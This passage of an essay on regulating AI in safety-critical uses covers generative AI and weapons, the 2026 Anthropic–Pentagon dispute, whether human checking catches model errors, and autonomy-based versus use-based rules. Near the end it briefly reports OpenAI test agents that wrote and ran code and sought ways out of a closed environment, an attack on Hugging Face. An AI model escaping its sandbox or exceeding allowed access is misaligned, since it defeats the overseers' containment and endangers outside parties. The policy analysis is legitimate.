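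Some of her evidence is out of date. She relies heavily on GPT-4, from 2023, which made successful plans in only about 12% of attempts in one study. She also cites hallucination rates of 33% to 79% for newer OpenAI models, but these came from tests of factual questions, many of them obscure, not from ordinary work. Her comparison with self-driving cars is less dated. In US crash reports, about twice as many crashes came from cars braking for nonexistent objects as from cars failing to detect real ones. These cars did not use generative AI, but their makers discovered how common the problem was only after putting them on public roads, which would be an irresponsible way to learn about a weapon's faults.

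She does not think human supervision justifies letting generative AI control weapons. Weapons work fast, and operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure tend to become overloaded and accept whatever the machine suggests. She therefore also opposes using generative AI to assist the people who control weapons.

Cummings goes too far when she extends her conclusion to every safety-critical system. A limiter at the pump can stop a wrong rate because the rate is a number, and it is easy to recognise when that number is dangerous, but no comparably simple device can tell a biological weapons plant from a baby milk factory. Her argument is much stronger where nobody can build an independent safeguard.

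#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over who should set such limits. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US military but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

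The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But he said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions.

When the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. On 26 March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked both measures, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim and concerned how the government had treated the company, and neither court was asked to decide whether a language model could safely control a weapon.

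The two sides' statements are less alike than they sound, because "human involvement" can mean very little. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, although Cummings describes US policy as if it did. An officer could count as involved by switching on a weapon that then finds its own targets for an hour.

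Khlaaf criticised Anthropic's position from the other direction, objecting that a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also too unreliable for decision support, such as proposing targets for an officer to approve. Anthropic's distinction makes sense only if the officer catches most of the model's errors. Suppose one proposal in 100 is wrong. If officers catch 90% of the wrong ones, one proposal in 1,000 leads to a wrongful strike. If they are rushed and catch only 10%, about one in 111 does, close to the rate of one in 100 with no officer.

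So Khlaaf's conclusion depends on how well people check the model's proposals as well as on the model's unreliability. An analyst who spends a day comparing a model's summary with satellite images may be a real safeguard. But until someone measures how well people check proposals under realistic time pressure, neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon can claim that an officer's approval makes an unreliable model safe enough.

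### Regulating by autonomy or by use

The table compares what the official documents use to decide how to treat a system.

| Law or guidance | Label "agent" | Intended use | Severity of failure | Person or safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No effect | Decides most cases | Can make part of a product a safety component | Required, but does not lower the class by itself |
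| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No effect, though autonomy may count | Does not decide | Decides whether extra duties apply | Does not decide |
| US medical-device law | No effect | Decides whether software is a device | Affects how strict the review is | Can exempt advice that a clinician is able to check |
| EU medical-device law | No effect | Decides whether software is a device | Affects the risk class | No general exemption |
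| CISA guidance | No effect | Separates safety decisions from other work | Main reason for the warning | Recommended for direct control, with a failsafe |
| Pentagon weapons directive | No effect | Covers weapons only | Part of the review | Human judgement required, but not approval of each target |

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that autonomy should have a much larger role. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on which step a program runs next. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches, operates tools, and decides whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code without a person's approval.

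Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people rises as they hand more control to a system, and that the highest level of autonomy isn't worth the risk. They cite a 1980 case in which American warning computers falsely reported a huge Soviet missile attack. People avoided a disaster by comparing the reports from different warning systems. An autonomous system with authority to respond might not have made the comparison.

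The scale ranks systems by how much the model influences which step comes next, so a dangerous system can rank below a safer one. The insulin pump belongs at the bottom if ordinary code gets one number an hour from the model and sends it to the pump, even though a wrong number could kill the patient. A model that writes and runs code to sort holiday photographs would be at the top. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would inspect the photo sorter instead of the pump.

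*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) partly avoids this problem. It ranks systems by the role left to the user, from an operator who directs every step to an observer who can only watch or use an emergency stop. It also proposes certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, given its abilities and surroundings. A hospital could get a certificate for a model that proposes rates to a nurse, but not for one that sets them. Someone would still have to analyse the ward's hazards, though, to decide on the certificate.

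British law on self-driving cars already combines the two approaches, using intended use to decide where a car may drive itself and degree of autonomy to decide who is responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car's self-driving feature needs authorisation for stated places and circumstances, which are much like an operational design domain. Once the feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and a company is responsible instead.

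Rules based on use can also miss dangers that come from a system's abilities, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI intended its agents for a test inside a closed environment, which should have endangered nobody outside it. The danger came from their ability to write code, run it and look for ways out, which puts a system at the top of Mitchell's scale. A regulator who asked about the agents' autonomy and access, and not only about the test's purpose, would have had a reason to inspect it.

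That doesn't show that nobody should build such agents. A critic of Mitchell's proposal could say that an agent running its own code on a sealed computer can't hurt anyone, so regulators should control access rather than ban the agent. But OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be sealed off, so a regulator who took this advice would need to test the seal rather than rely on the developer's description of it.
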